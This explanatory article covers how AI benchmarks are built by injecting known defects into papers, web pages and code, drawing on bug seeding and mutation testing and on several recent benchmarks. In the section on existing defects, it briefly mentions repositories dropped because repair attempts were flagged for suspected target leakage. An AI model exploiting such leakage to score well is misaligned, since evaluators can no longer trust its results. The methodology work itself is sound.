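# Benchmarks built by injecting known defects into real documents and code

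## What defect injection is and what it takes from software testing

Defect injection is a way of building tests for AI systems. The builder takes a real paper, web page, application or code repository (the artifact), deliberately adds a known defect, and asks a system to find or repair it. An untouched copy, the clean version, shows how the artifact should look or behave. Much of the vocabulary and several of the problems come from software testing, where people have planted bugs deliberately since about 1970.

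A benchmark builder can inject a defect into a two-column conference paper by widening a results table in its LaTeX source, the markup that a compiler turns into PDF pages. The table should then run past the edge of its column and into the neighbouring text. A model receives the altered paper and has to notice the overflow and fix it. *PaperFit* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this edit and twelve others in a benchmark of 200 papers.

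Suppose the original author had wrapped that table in a `\resizebox` command, which scales its contents to a set width. The builder makes the edit, the paper still compiles, and the table still fits on the page in slightly smaller type. A model that reports no overflow is correct but is marked wrong. Such an edit is inert, meaning that it changes the source but causes no observable failure. Checking that the paper still compiles would not catch it, and that is the only check Yu and colleagues list for the table-widening edit.

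### Why not collect real defects?

Real defects are plentiful but rarely well labeled. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into machine-learning papers, discusses the alternatives to injection. Withdrawn papers come with retraction notes, but these are often vague and may not identify the exact error. Experts can label errors accurately by hand, but the work is slow. Son and colleagues ended up with 91 annotated errors in 83 papers, while the automated pipeline behind *FLAWS* produced 713 paper-error pairs.

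Withdrawn preprints are also hard to score against. A preprint may contain mistakes besides the one that led to its withdrawal, and a model that correctly reports one of those is marked wrong. Injection reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the original document or code can already contain defects. Xi and colleagues started from peer-reviewed papers partly for this reason.

Injecting defects gives the benchmark's builder control. The builder knows what each defect is and where it is, can put the same kind of defect into a hundred different papers, and can vary the number of defects in one paper to see what changes. But injected defects may not be realistic, because they come from someone's list of things that go wrong or are generated by a language model as plausible mistakes. Real defects, which come from deadlines, misunderstandings and half-finished edits, may look different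 and be easier or harder to spot.

### Faults, errors and failures

"Bug" can mean three things, and the inert table edit shows why testers separate them. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues give the standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. They add that many errors never reach the part of the state a user can perceive, and they call a fault dormant as long as it causes no error.

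In an ordinary program, the fault is in the source text, the error is a wrong value in memory, and the failure is a wrong output. A benchmark builder who edits the source text can only introduce faults directly, but the benchmark requires faults that cause failures.

Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course notes that follows a textbook by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, uses a small function that counts the zeros in a list. Here it is in Python:

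```python
def num_zero(arr):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):
        if arr[i] == 0: count += 1
    return count
```

The fault is in line 3. Python numbers list elements from 0, so the loop should start at 0, and as written it never reads the first element. Four conditions have to hold before anyone sees a failure:

- Reachability: execution gets to the fault.
- Infection: executing the fault puts the program into a wrong state.
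- Propagation: the wrong state carries through to the output.
- Revealability: whoever or whatever checks the output looks at the part that is wrong.

Testers abbreviate these conditions as RIPR. Every call that passes a list to this function reaches line 3 and so meets the first condition. Whether it meets the others depends on the input.

| Input | Correct result | Actual result | What happens |
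|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | 0 | 0 | The loop body never runs in either version, so no wrong state arises |
| `[4, 6, 0]` | 1 | 1 | `i` starts at 1 instead of 0, but the skipped element was not a zero |
| `[0, 4, 6]` | 1 | 0 | The skipped element was a zero, and the count comes out wrong |

Infection therefore requires a list with at least one element, and propagation requires the first element to be zero. Even then, a test can miss the failure. If it runs the function on `[0, 4, 6]` and checks only that the result is a whole number, it will pass because the function returns 0.

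That last condition concerns the oracle, the testers' word for whatever decides whether an output is right. An oracle can be a stored expected value, a compiler, a numerical metric or a human judge. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) notes that automated tests usually examine only specific portions of the output, so an oracle misses any wrong value outside them. The older model stopped at propagation. Li and Offutt added revealability to cover automated tests, according to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), which also cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that deliberately altered programs escape detection mainly because the infection does not propagate.

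The four conditions also apply to the table that did not overflow. LaTeX has to read the edited lines, which it will not do if they are in a file that the main document no longer includes. Those lines have to make the table wider internally, and they did. The extra width has to survive until LaTeX lays out the page, but `\resizebox` cancelled it. Then somebody has to look at the page. A successful compile does not establish any of these conditions, not even reachability, because a paper still compiles when LaTeX never reads the damaged file.

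### Seeding bugs in order to count them

Gerald Weinberg described planting bugs in programs, which he called "bebugging", in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1970). He wanted to train and evaluate programmers, and to cure them of overconfidence. A system would put random errors into a program and record their locations out of the programmer's sight. The programmer would know that the program contained errors and that someone else had put them there. Weinberg borrowed the idea from air-defence radar, where operators watched a screen for eight hours waiting for very rare events. Artificial events kept them alert and made it possible to measure their performance. He conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft.

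The best-known use of seeding is an estimate associated with Harlan Mills, who wrote about it at IBM in 1972. Someone seeds *S* bugs into a program. Testers who do not know which bugs are which find *s* of the seeded ones and *n* real ones. They have found a share *s*/*S* of the seeded bugs. If they have found the same share of the real ones, and *N* is the unknown number of real bugs, then *n*/*N* = *s*/*S*, and so

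*N* = *nS*/*s*

Say the tester seeds 20 bugs, and the team finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 real bugs, of which 10 are still hidden.

The estimate assumes that seeded and real bugs are equally easy to find. If the real ones were subtler, the team might have caught 75% of the seeded bugs but only half of the real ones. There would then be 60 real bugs, with 30 still hidden instead of the estimated 10. The team couldn't detect this error from the three observed numbers. Chance also matters with samples this small. If the team had found 14 or 16 seeded bugs instead of 15, the estimated total number of real bugs would have been about 43 or 37.5.

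The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) uses a fish-counting example to show when seeded bugs can be used to estimate the number of real ones. Wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub, a species introduced to a lake, and release them. Fishermen later report catching 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, which puts the untagged chub population at about 6,000. The same tags can't be used to estimate the lake's native trout unless trout and chub are equally easy to catch or the difference is known. The same condition applies to software, where seeded bugs are like the chub and real bugs are like the trout. The officers could solve the problem by tagging some trout, but testers can't do the equivalent with real bugs because they would remember the ones they had already found.

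*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions directly. The experiment started with 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task, and used them to produce 408 versions with one seeded error each. Difficulty was measured by the mean time a program ran before it failed. Some seeded errors and some of the programs' own errors were very hard to locate, which supports the idea that the two kinds are roughly comparable. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and occasionally a seeded error corrected a real one, which violates the estimate's assumption that errors do not interfere with each other. In a benchmark, an edit meant to damage an artifact can likewise improve it.

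Benchmarks also seed defects, but they mostly don't use the results to estimate how many real defects remain hidden. They report recall, the share of injected defects that the tested system finds, as a score in its own right. This is the fraction *s*/*S*, which Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, calls the "seed-discovery effectiveness" of testing. Expecting a system with 75% recall on injected defects to catch 75% of real ones requires the same assumption as the Mills estimate, that injected and real defects are equally easy to find.

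### Mutation testing

Mutation testing dates from the same decade. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (2011), trace it to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton and to publications by DeMillo and colleagues and by Hamlet in the late 1970s. Mutation testing introduces bugs by rule rather than at random. Each rule, called a mutation operator, makes one small change to a program's text, such as swapping a plus for a minus, deleting a statement or replacing a constant. Applying an operator at one place gives a mutant, a copy of the program with that single change. Baldwin and Sayward (1979), in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*, list 23 kinds of mutation for Fortran programs. The designers of the testing system they worked with had picked these to resemble a good programmer's mistakes.

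The tester runs a test suite on the original program and on every mutant. If some test gives a different result on a mutant, the suite has killed it. Otherwise the mutant survives. Consider a function that returns the smaller of two whole numbers:

```python
def minimum(a, b):
    m = a
    if b < a:
        m = b
    return m
```

One mutant changes line 2 to `m = b`, so the function always returns `b`. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) derives the killing condition for a mutant of this kind. Execution always reaches the change. Infection requires that `a` and `b` differ. Propagation requires that `b < a` be false, because otherwise the original also sets `m` to `b` and the two versions agree again. Together, these conditions reduce to `b > a`. A test with `a = 2, b = 1` gets 1 from both versions and does not detect the mutant,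 while a test with `a = 1, b = 2` gets 1 from the original and 2 from the mutant.

Another mutant changes `b < a` in line 3 to `b <= a`. The two comparisons give different results only when `a` and `b` are equal, and in that case the mutant sets `m` to `b`, which is the value it already had. A mutant like this, which behaves the same as the original on every input, is called an equivalent mutant.

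Equivalent mutants matter because they distort the grade. The mutation score of a test suite is

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that are not equivalent

so a tester who fails to recognise an equivalent mutant leaves it in the denominator and blames the tests for missing something that no test could catch. *Fault-Based Testing* works through a case with four mutants of a program that converts line endings in text files. The test suite kills one of them, which looks like 25%. But one of the survivors had only changed a check that a counter is "at least" the buffer limit into a check that it "equals" the limit. The counter rises by one at a time and the program stops on hitting the limit, so the counter can never jump past it. With that mutant out of the count the score is one in three.

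A person can recognise an equivalent mutant in a short program, and software can recognise many, but no procedure can recognise all of them. Baldwin and Sayward prove this with a program that contains two arbitrary routines, P1 and P2. The program begins with a jump to P1, runs it and stops, so P2 never executes. A standard mutation redirects the jump to P2. The mutant is equivalent to the original exactly when P1 and P2 behave alike on every input. A procedure that could always recognise an equivalent mutant could therefore decide whether any two routines compute the same thing, and mathematicians had already proved that no procedure can do that, even for a restricted class of functions. Baldwin and Sayward instead turned to partial methods that apply the techniques of optimising compilers in reverse, and accepted that a human might have to make the final decision.

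In mutation testing, strong mutation counts a mutant as killed only when the outputs differ, while weak mutation counts it as soon as the internal state differs. Weak mutation saves running time but, as *Fault-Based Testing* points out, can "kill" a mutant whose change never has any observable effect. A benchmark builder who confirms that an edit altered a table's internal width but never looks at the page is using something like weak mutation.

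### Turning the method around

Mutation testing uses mutants to grade a test suite. In a benchmark of injected defects, the builder instead uses tests or some other oracle to certify each mutant, then uses the certified mutants to grade an AI system.

The reversal changes what a surviving mutant means. In mutation testing, a survivor is informative, but somebody has to work out whether it reveals a gap in the tests or is an equivalent mutant. An uncertified mutant is a liability in a benchmark, so the builder can discard it without finding out why no difference appeared. This makes the undecidability result much less of an obstacle. Proving that two programs never differ may be impossible, but the builder needs only one input on which they do differ, or one page where the table visibly overflows.

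Discarding survivors can also skew the benchmark, though, because it keeps only the defects that the builder's oracle could detect. If that oracle is a thin test suite, the benchmark will lean towards faults that thin test suites catch. Subtler faults, arguably the more interesting test for a strong model, will be discarded along with the edits that have no effect.

Comparing a mutant with the original program can also miss bugs in the original. In the line-ending example, a new test on a file with mixed Unix and DOS line endings killed one more mutant. It should have killed another, but the original program had a bug and failed on that file in the same way as the mutant. One of the textbook's authors used the program regularly and believed it to be correct. Comparing each output with a known correct one would have exposed the bug, but somebody has to establish what the correct output is.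 This is called the human oracle problem, and Jia and Harman describe the work as often the most expensive part of testing.

Testers justify small artificial changes with two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that real programs are close to correct, so real faults amount to small changes in the code. The coupling effect holds that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Jia and Harman cite experiments by Offutt in which tests that killed the single-change mutants of small programs also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. This evidence does not transfer to benchmarks for language models, because it concerns test data. It gives no reason to think that a model able to spot a flipped comparison will also spot a design mistake spread over six files. Studies that compare mutants with real faults address a different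 question.

A builder first chooses artifacts and confirms that the clean versions work. For each artifact, the builder picks a kind of defect and a site (a place in the source that can hold it), records the intended defect, and makes the edit. The builder then does a differential check, running or rendering the clean and altered versions in the same way and comparing the results, and discards the items where the defect did not appear. The builder sorts the rest by difficulty, gives the altered versions to the AI system, and scores its answers or repairs against the recorded defects.

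## Choosing the artifacts, the kinds of defect and the places to inject them

A benchmark builder's choices of artifact, kind of defect and injection site depend on one another. For example, the builder can widen a table only in a paper that has one, and can remove a form's error message only from a web page that has a form.

### Screening the artifacts

Xi and colleagues used papers from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and kept only those first posted online after January 2025. This reduces the risk of memorisation, since a model trained on the original paper might detect that a passage has changed without working out what is wrong with it. The five models they tested had stated training cutoffs between July 2024 and March 2025, so the one with the latest cutoff may already have been trained on some of the papers. Newer models may well have been trained on the original papers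 too, which makes the date restriction less effective over time.

The papers also had to have LaTeX source, which left 623. A model can edit markup precisely, whereas a PDF first has to go through character recognition, which adds noise.

LaTeX source downloaded from the internet does not always compile. Yu and colleagues tested this first, in a controlled build environment, and dropped any paper that failed or relied on private macro packages. Xi and colleagues compiled their papers only after inserting and filtering the errors. Problems such as missing files and unresolved dependencies then reduced one of their two sets from 526 papers to 448 and the other from 341 to 265. These problems seem to come from the source packages rather than the inserted errors, so compiling first would probably have saved a lot of work.

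An artifact must also contain whatever the defects act on. Yu and colleagues require at least three figures and two tables, because six of their thirteen edits act on figures or tables, for instance by pushing a figure onto a page of its own. This requirement excludes theory papers with no tables. Among the papers that qualify, some edits fit in more places than others. Yu and colleagues used the edit that opens a vertical gap on the last page of a two-column paper 16 times. They used an over-long formula, which doesn't need a two-column layout, 80 times.

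Machine-learning code raises a different problem, because its main output is a score that can vary from run to run. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) injects bugs into repositories that train and evaluate models, then asks coding agents to repair them. The benchmark includes a repository only if it runs fast, its score is stable between runs, and the score responds to changes in the code.

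Speed matters because the builder has to rerun the whole pipeline for every check. Wu and colleagues tested 1,068 injected bugs one at a time for their hardest group of tasks. Stability matters because they count a bug as real only if the program crashes or its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the clean version's run-to-run variation. A bug that lowers accuracy by one percentage point therefore counts if the clean score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which sets the threshold at 0.6 points, but not if the standard deviation is 1 point, which sets it at 3. Where nobody has measured the variation, the rule is a 10% drop. The last condition rules out tasks where the score hardly moves whatever happens to the code, since no bug would register on them.

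A public benchmark needs permission to distribute altered copies of its artifacts, so licensing also limits which ones it can use. *TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026), a benchmark for repairing documents that no longer compile, starts from 743 openly licensed documents in LaTeX, Markdown and Typst, a newer typesetting language. None of them is a template written by a language model.

### Defects that are already there

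An artifact can pass all of these screens and still contain defects. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built a benchmark of errors in financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and compared it with 50 real documents. The real documents contained 187 errors, an average of 3.7 each, while the benchmark has 4.2 annotated errors per document. If the documents chosen for injection resemble those 50, they already contain nearly as many errors as are injected.

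Existing defects do less harm in a repair benchmark that measures success against the clean version, because the clean version has them too. They can still make an artifact unusable. Wu and colleagues dropped 16 of their 200 training repositories after automated audits flagged every repair attempt on them for suspected target leakage, where a model scores suspiciously well because it has access to the answers it is supposed to predict. Existing defects harm a detection benchmark more directly, since a system may report a genuine defect that nobody recorded.

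Peer review lowers the number of existing defects, but web pages don't go through peer review. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the problem page by page. They train a small model to spot 19 kinds of bad interface design, including poor contrast, manipulative wording and uneven spacing. A program first parses each page and lists which of the 19 violations the page could hold. Some of the rules are:

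| Violation | Example | What the page needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trick question | A consent box worded as a double negative | A form |
| Misdirection | A bright "Subscribe" button next to a nearly invisible "No thanks" | At least two buttons or similar actions |
| Error shown by colour alone | An invalid field marked only by a red border | A form with an input field |
| Too many ungrouped items | A flat menu of 15 entries | At least seven items in a list, menu, form or grid |

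The builder discards pages that can't hold any violation. A large "teacher" model then marks which of the 19 kinds of violation each remaining page already has. Reporting one of these doesn't affect the small model's score unless the builder also injects it. The small model loses points for reporting a kind that the teacher marked absent and the builder didn't inject. If the teacher finds four kinds on a page and the builder injects two of the other 15, the score covers those 15, and the small model should report only the two that were injected.

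If the teacher overlooks an existing violation, the page gets the wrong label, and the small model loses points for correctly flagging the violation. The same teacher also injects the violations and confirms them, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked its labels. A tendency to miss certain violations would therefore affect both the positive and the negative labels.

The pages are also not strictly real artifacts. Mehta and colleagues started with scraped web pages, because pages generated from scratch tend to look alike, and had a language model rebuild each one in three rounds. The model planned a design, wrote the page with a randomly chosen palette and layout, and then added more sections. The scraped collection was mostly articles (59%) and home pages (15%), but manipulative design is concentrated in checkout and login pages, so they sampled evenly across page types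 before rebuilding. Rebuilding made the pages richer, which gave the injector more material to work with. It did not make them clean, so they still needed the teacher's screening.

Other builders also make some of their artifacts. An automated pipeline generated 190 of the 222 repositories in *BuggyMLE* from public datasets. Wu and colleagues built another 22 themselves because the competitions they were adapting came with data and a grading script but no code. Only the remaining ten come from an existing library written by people. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can find bugs by clicking through web applications. Ten of their 20 applications are open-source projects, and the rest are AI-generated imitations of commercial products such as Gmail and Notion, whose source code isn't public. Wang and colleagues argue that such agents will have to test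 AI-generated software. That is a fair defence for their purpose, but it wouldn't apply to a benchmark meant to represent code written by people.

### Where the kinds of defect come from

The simplest way to get a list of defects is to ask people who know the field. He et al. worked with finance experts and language models to define 15 types of error at three levels. Spotting first-level errors, such as the date "April 31", takes only general knowledge. Second-level errors require knowledge of finance, such as a sentence that describes raising equity through "debt financing". Third-level errors require reasoning across the document, as when the deadline for submitting bids falls a day after the bids are opened. For each type, the experts wrote "error seeds", which are examples of mistakes commonly seen in real documents, and GPT-4o produced new errors modelled on them.

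Expert lists can cover errors of meaning that leave no trace in bug trackers or compiler logs. But they depend on what the experts remember, and He and colleagues concede that the real variety of errors is virtually limitless. A list also doesn't show how common each type is, though the 50 real documents gave some indication. In those documents, 54.5% of the errors were at the general level and 17.8% at the reasoning level. He and colleagues changed these proportions to 42.9% and 26.8% in their benchmark to test the levels more evenly, so an overall score gives more weight to reasoning errors than real documents would.

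A builder can also take the list of defects from published standards, as Mehta and colleagues did with web accessibility guidelines, catalogues of deceptive design and the psychology of perception. They kept a principle only if a violation of it could be injected into a single static page and confirmed from the page or its source. That rule excludes keyboard navigation problems and inconsistencies between pages, which may matter just as much to users.

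Venkateshmurthy collected real mistakes that people had made. Most came from TeX Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for LaTeX users. Venkateshmurthy took the 500 most viewed of the site's 2,655 error questions with accepted answers, and another 500 at random so that popular questions wouldn't dominate. Other mistakes came from GitHub and the manuals of 13 LaTeX packages. GitHub was a poor source because few changes to a document are pure repairs. A search found 1,662 changes, but only 71 involved a single LaTeX file, altered fewer than 20 lines and had a message about a fix.

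Venkateshmurthy compiled every candidate and kept the 237 that crashed. Of these, 69 needed changes in several places at once, such as a new language setting together with different packages. Venkateshmurthy excluded those 69 because each planned operator would make only one local change, which left 168. This omission is significant because it removes 29% of the verified crashes, arguably the more intricate ones.

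Two people then labelled the 168 faults independently, without an agreed list of labels, and Venkateshmurthy merged the labels into 18 categories. The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The coders agreed on 41% of the faults and would have agreed on 11% by chance, so κ = 0.30 / 0.89 ≈ 0.34, which is low. Venkateshmurthy attributes this mainly to the coders working at different levels of detail, since one used 22 broad labels and the other used 120 nearly case-specific phrases.

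Some of the disagreement comes from real ambiguity in the categories. If an author uses the `\includegraphics` command without loading the package that defines it, one coder can call this an undefined command and another a missing package. Both labels are defensible, and Venkateshmurthy settled such cases with written rules. A program that applies the rules matched the first coder's labels with a kappa of 0.64, although this shows only that the rules are clear enough to automate. The low agreement makes the category frequencies less reliable, but the faults themselves are real, because every one of them stopped the compiler. Undefined commands are the largest category at 18.5%, but a different pair of coders might have put many of them in other categories.

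The resulting library has 48 operators, including one that deletes a closing brace and another that adds a package that works only if the user changes a compiler setting. The link between the operators and the mined faults is looser than the word "grounded" in the paper's title suggests. Some operators existed before the study, which then refined them. The 25 LaTeX operators cover 13 of the 18 categories, and the omitted categories include input-encoding faults, which made up 9.5% of the sample. Venkateshmurthy designed the other 23 operators, for Typst and Markdown, by analogy rather than from mined faults. Forum questions probably also overrepresent errors that people couldn't fix alone, since few people post about errors they can fix quickly.

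Wang and colleagues started from bug fixes instead of requests for help, searching the histories of 22 open-source applications for fixes whose effect a user could see. To find bugs in how an application responds, they looked for fixes that came with a test containing at least three user actions and a check of the result, which gave 1,893 candidates. Display bugs rarely come with such tests, so they searched for commit messages that mentioned layout, rendering or styling, which gave another 1,750. After removing duplicates, they had 3,595 fixes.

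To stop a few large projects from dominating, they sampled at most 45 fixes per project from the 3,595 and gave those to a language model. For each fix, the model recorded the expected behaviour, the user action that exposes the bug, and a "code signature", a description of the code structure in which the bug can occur. Bugs that originated outside the visible part of the application were excluded. This produced 861 descriptions, about a quarter of the original number, and a second pass grouped them into 26 patterns. One pattern, in which a button or link is missing the code that should run when it is clicked, comes from 15 fixes in 12 projects. Another, in which something cuts off or covers the options in a menu, comes from 34 fixes in 18 projects.

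Unlike complaints, fixes show the code before and after the change, which makes a code signature possible, and they give the builder target frequencies for each kind of bug. In the finished benchmark, the share of each of five broad categories is within five percentage points of its share in the mined fixes. But a bug enters the collection only if a developer noticed it, fixed it, and left a suitable test or commit message. The collection therefore misses bugs that go unnoticed for years, which are the ones an automated tester would be most useful for finding.

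Wu and colleagues let an AI agent choose the bugs instead of working from a list. The agent explores a repository and adds whatever plausible bugs fit, anywhere from data loading to evaluation. The only quota is on how much code changes, measured in files, lines and separate blocks. This freedom lets the agent invent bugs that depend on the particular dataset, such as discarding too many negative examples, which a general catalogue would be unlikely to include. But nothing connects the bugs to the mistakes engineers make or how often they make them, so Wu and colleagues had to assess plausibility afterwards. An expert accepted 27 of 30 sampled bugs as plausible in production code, while a language model that rated bugs for realism gave fewer than half of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

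Xi and colleagues also avoid fixed error types, because a general list may have little to do with what a given paper argues. But they constrain the model inventing the errors, which must first list the paper's main falsifiable claims and then write one error to undermine each. From the same 623 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025 errors and GPT 5 produced 9,154, so the choice of model greatly affects the raw number of errors.

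### Finding places to inject

When Xi and colleagues choose a claim, they also largely determine where the error goes. In the work of He and colleagues, the choice of passage depends on the type of error. For a calculation error, they look for paragraphs with more than three numbers. For a contradiction, they join paragraphs that share figures or terms, sometimes from opposite ends of the document, so that a reader has to connect distant passages to notice it. They also match the type of error to the document, putting conflicting clauses in contracts and wrong units in research reports. Venkateshmurthy's operators find eligible places by parsing the document's structure, then pick one using a random number generator with a fixed seed, so anyone can reproduce the choice.

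Applications are harder, because much of their source code never produces anything on the screen. Wang and colleagues find usable sites in four steps.

1. A program scans the source for places that might produce something visible, namely code that responds to user actions and text that the application fills in as it runs. It makes a copy of the application in which each of these sites carries a unique identifier. The copy is otherwise identical to the original, and it becomes the clean version.
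2. They run the copy. When a site produces an element on the page, its identifier appears on that element in the Document Object Model, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. If an identifier never appears, the site has not produced anything visible.
3. A crawler starts at the entry page and clicks every element it can, at most once each, resetting the server and the browser's storage before it follows each path. It records the clicks that lead to each identified element. The sites whose elements it reaches are the injectable sites.
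4. A filter pairs the injectable sites with the defect patterns and keeps the pairs that could work.

If *S* is the set of injectable sites in an application and *P* is the set of 26 patterns, the feasible set is

*F* = {(*s*, *p*) ∈ *S* × *P* : the code signature of *p* matches *s*}

Consider a small application with three sites and two patterns. The file `Editor.jsx` contains a Save button and a word count, and `Customers.jsx` contains a customer's name that links to that customer's page. The first pattern, a dead button, needs code that responds to a click. The second, a link to the wrong page, needs code that navigates somewhere. There are six possible pairs:

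| Site | File | Dead button | Wrong destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save button | `Editor.jsx` | feasible | no |
| Word count | `Editor.jsx` | feasible by file only | no |
| Customer link | `Customers.jsx` | no | feasible |

In practice, the filter checks whether the site's source file contains a matching structure anywhere, not whether the site itself does, as the definition requires. `Editor.jsx` has a click handler for the Save button, so the filter also pairs the dead-button pattern with the word count, which isn't clickable. Wang and colleagues keep the filter loose on purpose and let the language model that writes the edit reject pairs that make no sense. The loose filter takes little computation, which matters because the number of pairs grows quickly. One of their applications has 249 sites, which makes 249 × 26 = 6,474 pairs before filtering. The pipeline then samples from the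 feasible pairs, using each site at most once and each pattern at most five times per application.

The crawl establishes reachability, one of the four conditions for a visible failure, in advance because it records a route that a user could follow to every site. It can't show that a particular edit will change anything once the user gets there, so the pipeline still has to test each edit by replaying it.

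The crawl also limits where defects can go, because the crawler only clicks. It never reaches a screen that appears only after someone types a valid entry into a form, so the benchmark can't place a defect there. The ten imitation products have 2,584 injection sites in 55,000 lines of code, while the ten open-source projects have only 1,677 in 163,000 lines. Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitations have many visible controls with little logic behind them. The imitations also contain 55 of the 95 defects in the finished benchmark, including 21 of the 23 that take at least three actions to reach.

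## Recording the intended defect separately from the edit

Once a builder has chosen a kind of defect and a place for it, they need to record both the intended defect and its realization. The intended defect is the failure the reader or user should encounter, such as a figure wider than its column. The realization is the edit to the source that should produce that failure. The edit is enough to create the altered file, but the intended defect needs its own record because many different edits can cause the same failure, and one edit can cause different failures in different documents, or none.

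Yu and colleagues recorded both the intended defect and the edit in their benchmark, PaperFit-Bench. It contains 20 papers for each of ten templates, the formatting files that conferences and journals supply to authors. Yu and colleagues removed the appendices and then applied thirteen kinds of edit in five classes. In the table, a float is a figure or table that LaTeX positions automatically.

| Class | Edit | Times used |
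|---|---|---|
| Use of space | Shorten paragraphs so that a single line is stranded at the top or bottom of a page | 59 |
| | Add white space before the bibliography | 72 |
| | Open a vertical gap on the last page of a two-column paper | 16 |
| | Open a vertical gap inside a column of text | 13 |
| Float placement | Push a float onto a page of its own | 50 |
| | Enlarge a graphic beyond the available width | 48 |
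| | Shrink a graphic until it is noticeably too small | 51 |
| Table width | Scale a table with `\resizebox` | 73 |
| | Widen a table beyond its column | 79 |
| Overflow | Add a long string that cannot break across lines | 68 |
| | Insert a formula wider than the line | 80 |
| Change of template | Move the paper to another template with unsuitable image widths | 76 |
| | Move the paper to another template and reduce the text height | 76 |

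The edits total 761, almost four per paper. For each paper, Yu and colleagues store a "disturbance manifest" that lists the intended defects and the source edits meant to cause them. They use the manifest as the record of what they intended and the compiled and rendered paper as evidence of what actually failed.

### One figure, several edits

Suppose the clean version of a paper contains a plot that exactly fills its column. Any of these three edits might make it too wide:

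```latex
% Clean version
\includegraphics[width=\linewidth]{plot}

% Three possible edits
\includegraphics[width=1.3\linewidth]{plot}
\includegraphics[width=12cm]{plot}
\includegraphics[width=\textwidth]{plot}
```

Inside an ordinary figure, `\linewidth` is the width of the current column, while `\textwidth` is the width of the whole text block. The two differ only in papers with more than one column. Take a two-column template with 8 cm columns and a 1 cm gap, which makes the text block 17 cm wide, and a single-column template with a 14 cm text block:

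| Edit | Two columns of 8 cm | One column of 14 cm |
|---|---|---|
| `width=1.3\linewidth` | 10.4 cm wide, overflows by 2.4 cm | 18.2 cm wide, overflows by 4.2 cm |
| `width=12cm` | Overflows by 4 cm | Fits, but is 2 cm narrower than before |
| `width=\textwidth` | 17 cm wide, overflows by 9 cm | 14 cm wide, no change |

Setting the figure's width to `1.3\linewidth`, 12 cm or `\textwidth` makes it too wide in the two-column paper. In the single-column paper, only `1.3\linewidth` does. There, 12 cm makes the plot slightly small, and `\textwidth` has no effect.

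The builder can also make a plot too wide without editing the line that sets its width. If a single-column paper contains a 12 cm plot, switching the paper to the two-column template leaves the plot wider than its column. The edit is at the top of the main file, but the defect may be on page 6, so a scorer who knew only the edit's location would look in the wrong place.

A builder therefore needs accurate information about the template. Yu and colleagues list the CVPR/ICCV template as single-column in their summary of the papers, but later describe moving a paper from ICLR to CVPR as a change from one column to two. That entry is probably a slip, but a program that used it to choose edits would wrongly rule out `\textwidth` as having no effect.

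### What the record contains

A general defect record needs six fields. Here they are for the 12 cm plot in the two-column paper:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Defect type | Figure wider than its column |
| Target | Figure 3 |
| Expected symptom | The right side of the plot covers text in the neighbouring column |
| Edit | `width=\linewidth` becomes `width=12cm` |
| Location | `results.tex`, line 88 |
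| Evidence | Images of page 6 from the clean and altered versions, and a compiler warning that a line is 113.8 points (4 cm) too wide |

The builder can record the type, target and symptom before touching the source, then the edit and its location. The evidence should be added only after both versions have been rendered, and it should come from those renderings rather than from the edit. A builder who writes "figure overflows" in the evidence field because the width is now 12 cm has only repeated the intention. Yu and colleagues record the results of their checks in the manifest and describe all thirteen kinds of edit on their project page as programmatically validated, but they checked for the defect itself with only six.

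For a web application, the record also has to include steps that make the defect appear. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang and colleagues have a language model write the edit together with an "account" of it. The account describes the correct behaviour, without naming the defect, and the symptom a user would see. It also contains a reproduction script, a short sequence of clicks, typing and page reloads that should expose the symptom. Wang and colleagues treat the account as unverified until they have run the script on the clean and altered versions.

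Another field in the account records the symptom's distance, meaning whether it appears on the screen where the user triggers it or only elsewhere. In one application, a user who creates a storage bucket sees its correct name in the list of buckets, and the wrong name appears only in the dashboard's operation log. Anyone who compared the two versions only on the creation screen would conclude that the edit had no effect.

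### What can happen after the edit

The builder compares the altered version with the clean one and finds one of four results: the intended defect, no defect, a different defect, or the intended defect with side effects.

An edit to drawDB, an open-source database design tool, produced the intended defect. The Tables tab shows the number of tables, 0, in the clean version and "undefined" in the altered version. The builder can keep this item and its record unchanged.

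Inserting `width=\textwidth` into a single-column paper produces no visible defect. One injected edit can also cancel another. Yu and colleagues widen some tables and scale others with `\resizebox`. If both edits were applied to the same table, it would still fit on the page, but the manifest would list it as too wide.

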